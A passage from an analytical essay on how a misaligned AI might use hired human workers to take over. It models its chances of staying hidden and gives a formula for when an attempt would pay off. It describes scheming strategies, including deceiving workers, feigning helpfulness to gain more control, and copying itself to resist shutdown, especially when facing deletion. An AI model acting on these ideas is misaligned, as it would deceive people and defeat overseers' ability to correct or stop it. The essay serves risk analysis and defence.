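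The weakness of that arrangement is that every worker is connected to the AI. The workers may never have met, but their messages could come from linked accounts, their pay could come from the same source, and their instructions might share a recognisable style. One recruiter's phone linked a killing planned in Norway to one planned in England, and a seized database can link thousands of customers at once. Gig platforms, banks and AI companies each hold some of these records. An AI's chances may depend more on whether those companies compare their records than on whether any particular worker talks.

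### When exposure does not end the plan

The AI may not need to stay hidden if nobody can act on discovering it. Hagen similarly points out that a conspiracy only has to stay secret until it achieves its purpose. Karnofsky expects warning signs before a takeover but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win. This comparison is a reason to doubt that a warning will be enough, but it does not explain why governments would fail to act on one that came years earlier.

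Switching off the AI might be difficult even with a clear warning. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored group of computers, because even the most advanced models are fairly small. If it could also copy itself and adapt to attempts to stop it, shutting it down might be extraordinarily hard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that shutting down servers would become ineffective once AIs could reliably replicate.

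That conclusion is too strong for an AI that depends on hired people. Copies hidden on scattered computers might survive, but police could still arrest the facilitators, seize the building and freeze the money. The AI would still be running, but it would have lost most of its ability to act in the physical world. It could start again, but its opponents would be better informed. Running the strongest models may also take specialised equipment, which is harder to hide than an ordinary server, although smaller models are improving quickly.

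### Whether the gamble is worth taking

A plan can be possible and still be a bad choice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover relies heavily on AIs being so capable that they could succeed easily and by many different routes. An AI that might fail has a harder decision, because it has to compare the value of success with the consequences of failure and with the best it could do by cooperating.

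A takeover attempt is worthwhile for the AI only if the probability of success is greater than (B − F) / (S − F), where S is the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 60, the AI needs a better than 60 per cent chance. A plan that relied on 500 hires, each with a 1 per cent risk of causing it to fail, would have a chance of only about 0.7 per cent. But if the AI expected its developers to delete it soon, cooperation might be worth only 0.5, and even a 0.7 per cent chance would be enough.

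Carlsmith's framework also covers how an AI would have to behave while carrying out such a plan. An AI with only a few routes to power cannot easily avoid the ones its training has made it reluctant to take. Hiring unwitting workers requires lying to many people for a long time, so even an imperfect aversion to deception might rule it out. The plan also requires patience, because an AI that cared only about finishing this week's task would have no use for a headquarters that would be ready in three years.

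Some writers believe that lawful trade would serve most AIs better than conflict. An AI with unusual goals could earn wages and spend them on whatever it valued, much as people who disagree deeply still buy from each other. War destroys wealth, and anyone recruited for a takeover might reveal it. Hiring markets support this view, since an AI that can pay for ordinary work has less need to seize anything.

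The argument for trade assumes, however, that the AI could keep what it earned. Without legal personhood, it cannot own property or sue a customer who refuses to pay. Even with such rights, an AI might have less reason to trade if it wanted something no government would let it buy, or if it became so powerful that people had nothing left to offer it.

An AI might do better still by waiting. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that an AI's best strategy could be to do nothing suspicious, be as helpful as possible and let people put it in charge of more and more. Governments that feared falling behind their rivals might build it a protected site with its own power supply. An AI that had time to wait would have little reason to risk hiring a stranger. Hired help is more useful to one that has escaped, or that expects its developers to replace it.

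### Replacing, bridging and finishing

How much an AI could gain from hired people depends on what it needs them for. They could replace superior technology altogether, support the AI until it develops such technology, or carry out the few physical steps that a far more advanced AI could not do itself. The numbers of hires in this table are illustrative and again assume a risk of 1 per cent per hire.

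| Use of hired people | Hires | Chance of staying hidden | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing superior technology | 1,000 | 0.004% | Ordinary people with ordinary tools can defeat or paralyse a state |
| Bridging the period before the AI has it | 30 | 74% | The AI improves faster than its opponents do |
| Supplying the last physical steps | 5 | 95% | The AI is already far ahead, and somebody sells what it needs |

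Replacing superior technology with hired people is the least plausible option. It needs the most people, for jobs in which strangers have been least reliable. Even with a state behind them, Russia's recruits have not changed European policy. Better secrecy would not solve this, because a hidden plan can still be too weak to work.

Bridging requires much less of the workers. Someone has to rent a building, sign for equipment and keep it running, much as Chapman did with her laptops. This use is the closest to Karnofsky's account, and its chance of success depends heavily on how long the bridge has to last. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adjusted the formula for a group that changes in size, so it can be used to compare a short bridge with a long one. Suppose an AI steadily adds 100 workers a year, and each could still expose it after finishing the job. At the highest of Grimes's three rates,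 the AI has about a 99 per cent chance of staying hidden for one year and about a 75 per cent chance for five. If the risk of exposure were 1 per cent per person per year, the chance would be about 61 per cent for one year and almost zero for five.

In *The Problem*, MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as an extinction threat, says it does not expect AI to stay at the human level for long. If so, an AI might need to rely on hired people only briefly. A commenter on *The Problem* replied that several years of roughly human-level AI would substantially complicate the argument for takeover, because more advanced systems would then arrive in a world that already had capable AIs working for people. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months at this stage could provide millions of person-years of safety research. The time an AI spends relying on hired people therefore also helps its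 opponents, who do not have to hide their work.

An AI that had designed something far beyond human science would still need somebody to make or assemble the first version. These last physical steps would take the fewest hired people, but they may be impossible without them. Five ordinary orders to legitimate suppliers would be hard to notice, and the workers would not need to be loyal or understand what they were making. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the AI could get that far ahead through thought and simulation alone, since GPT-5 needed thousands of real experiments just to improve a known recipe.

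Such a plan would also be easier to stop than one made up of thousands of interchangeable errands. If success depends on five particular steps, a supplier that refuses one of them can stop the whole plan. If each supplier of a critical material independently refused 90 per cent of suspicious orders, an AI that tried ten suppliers would still have about a 65 per cent chance of finding one that accepted. If the first supplier to refuse warned the other nine, that chance could fall to little more than 10 per cent.
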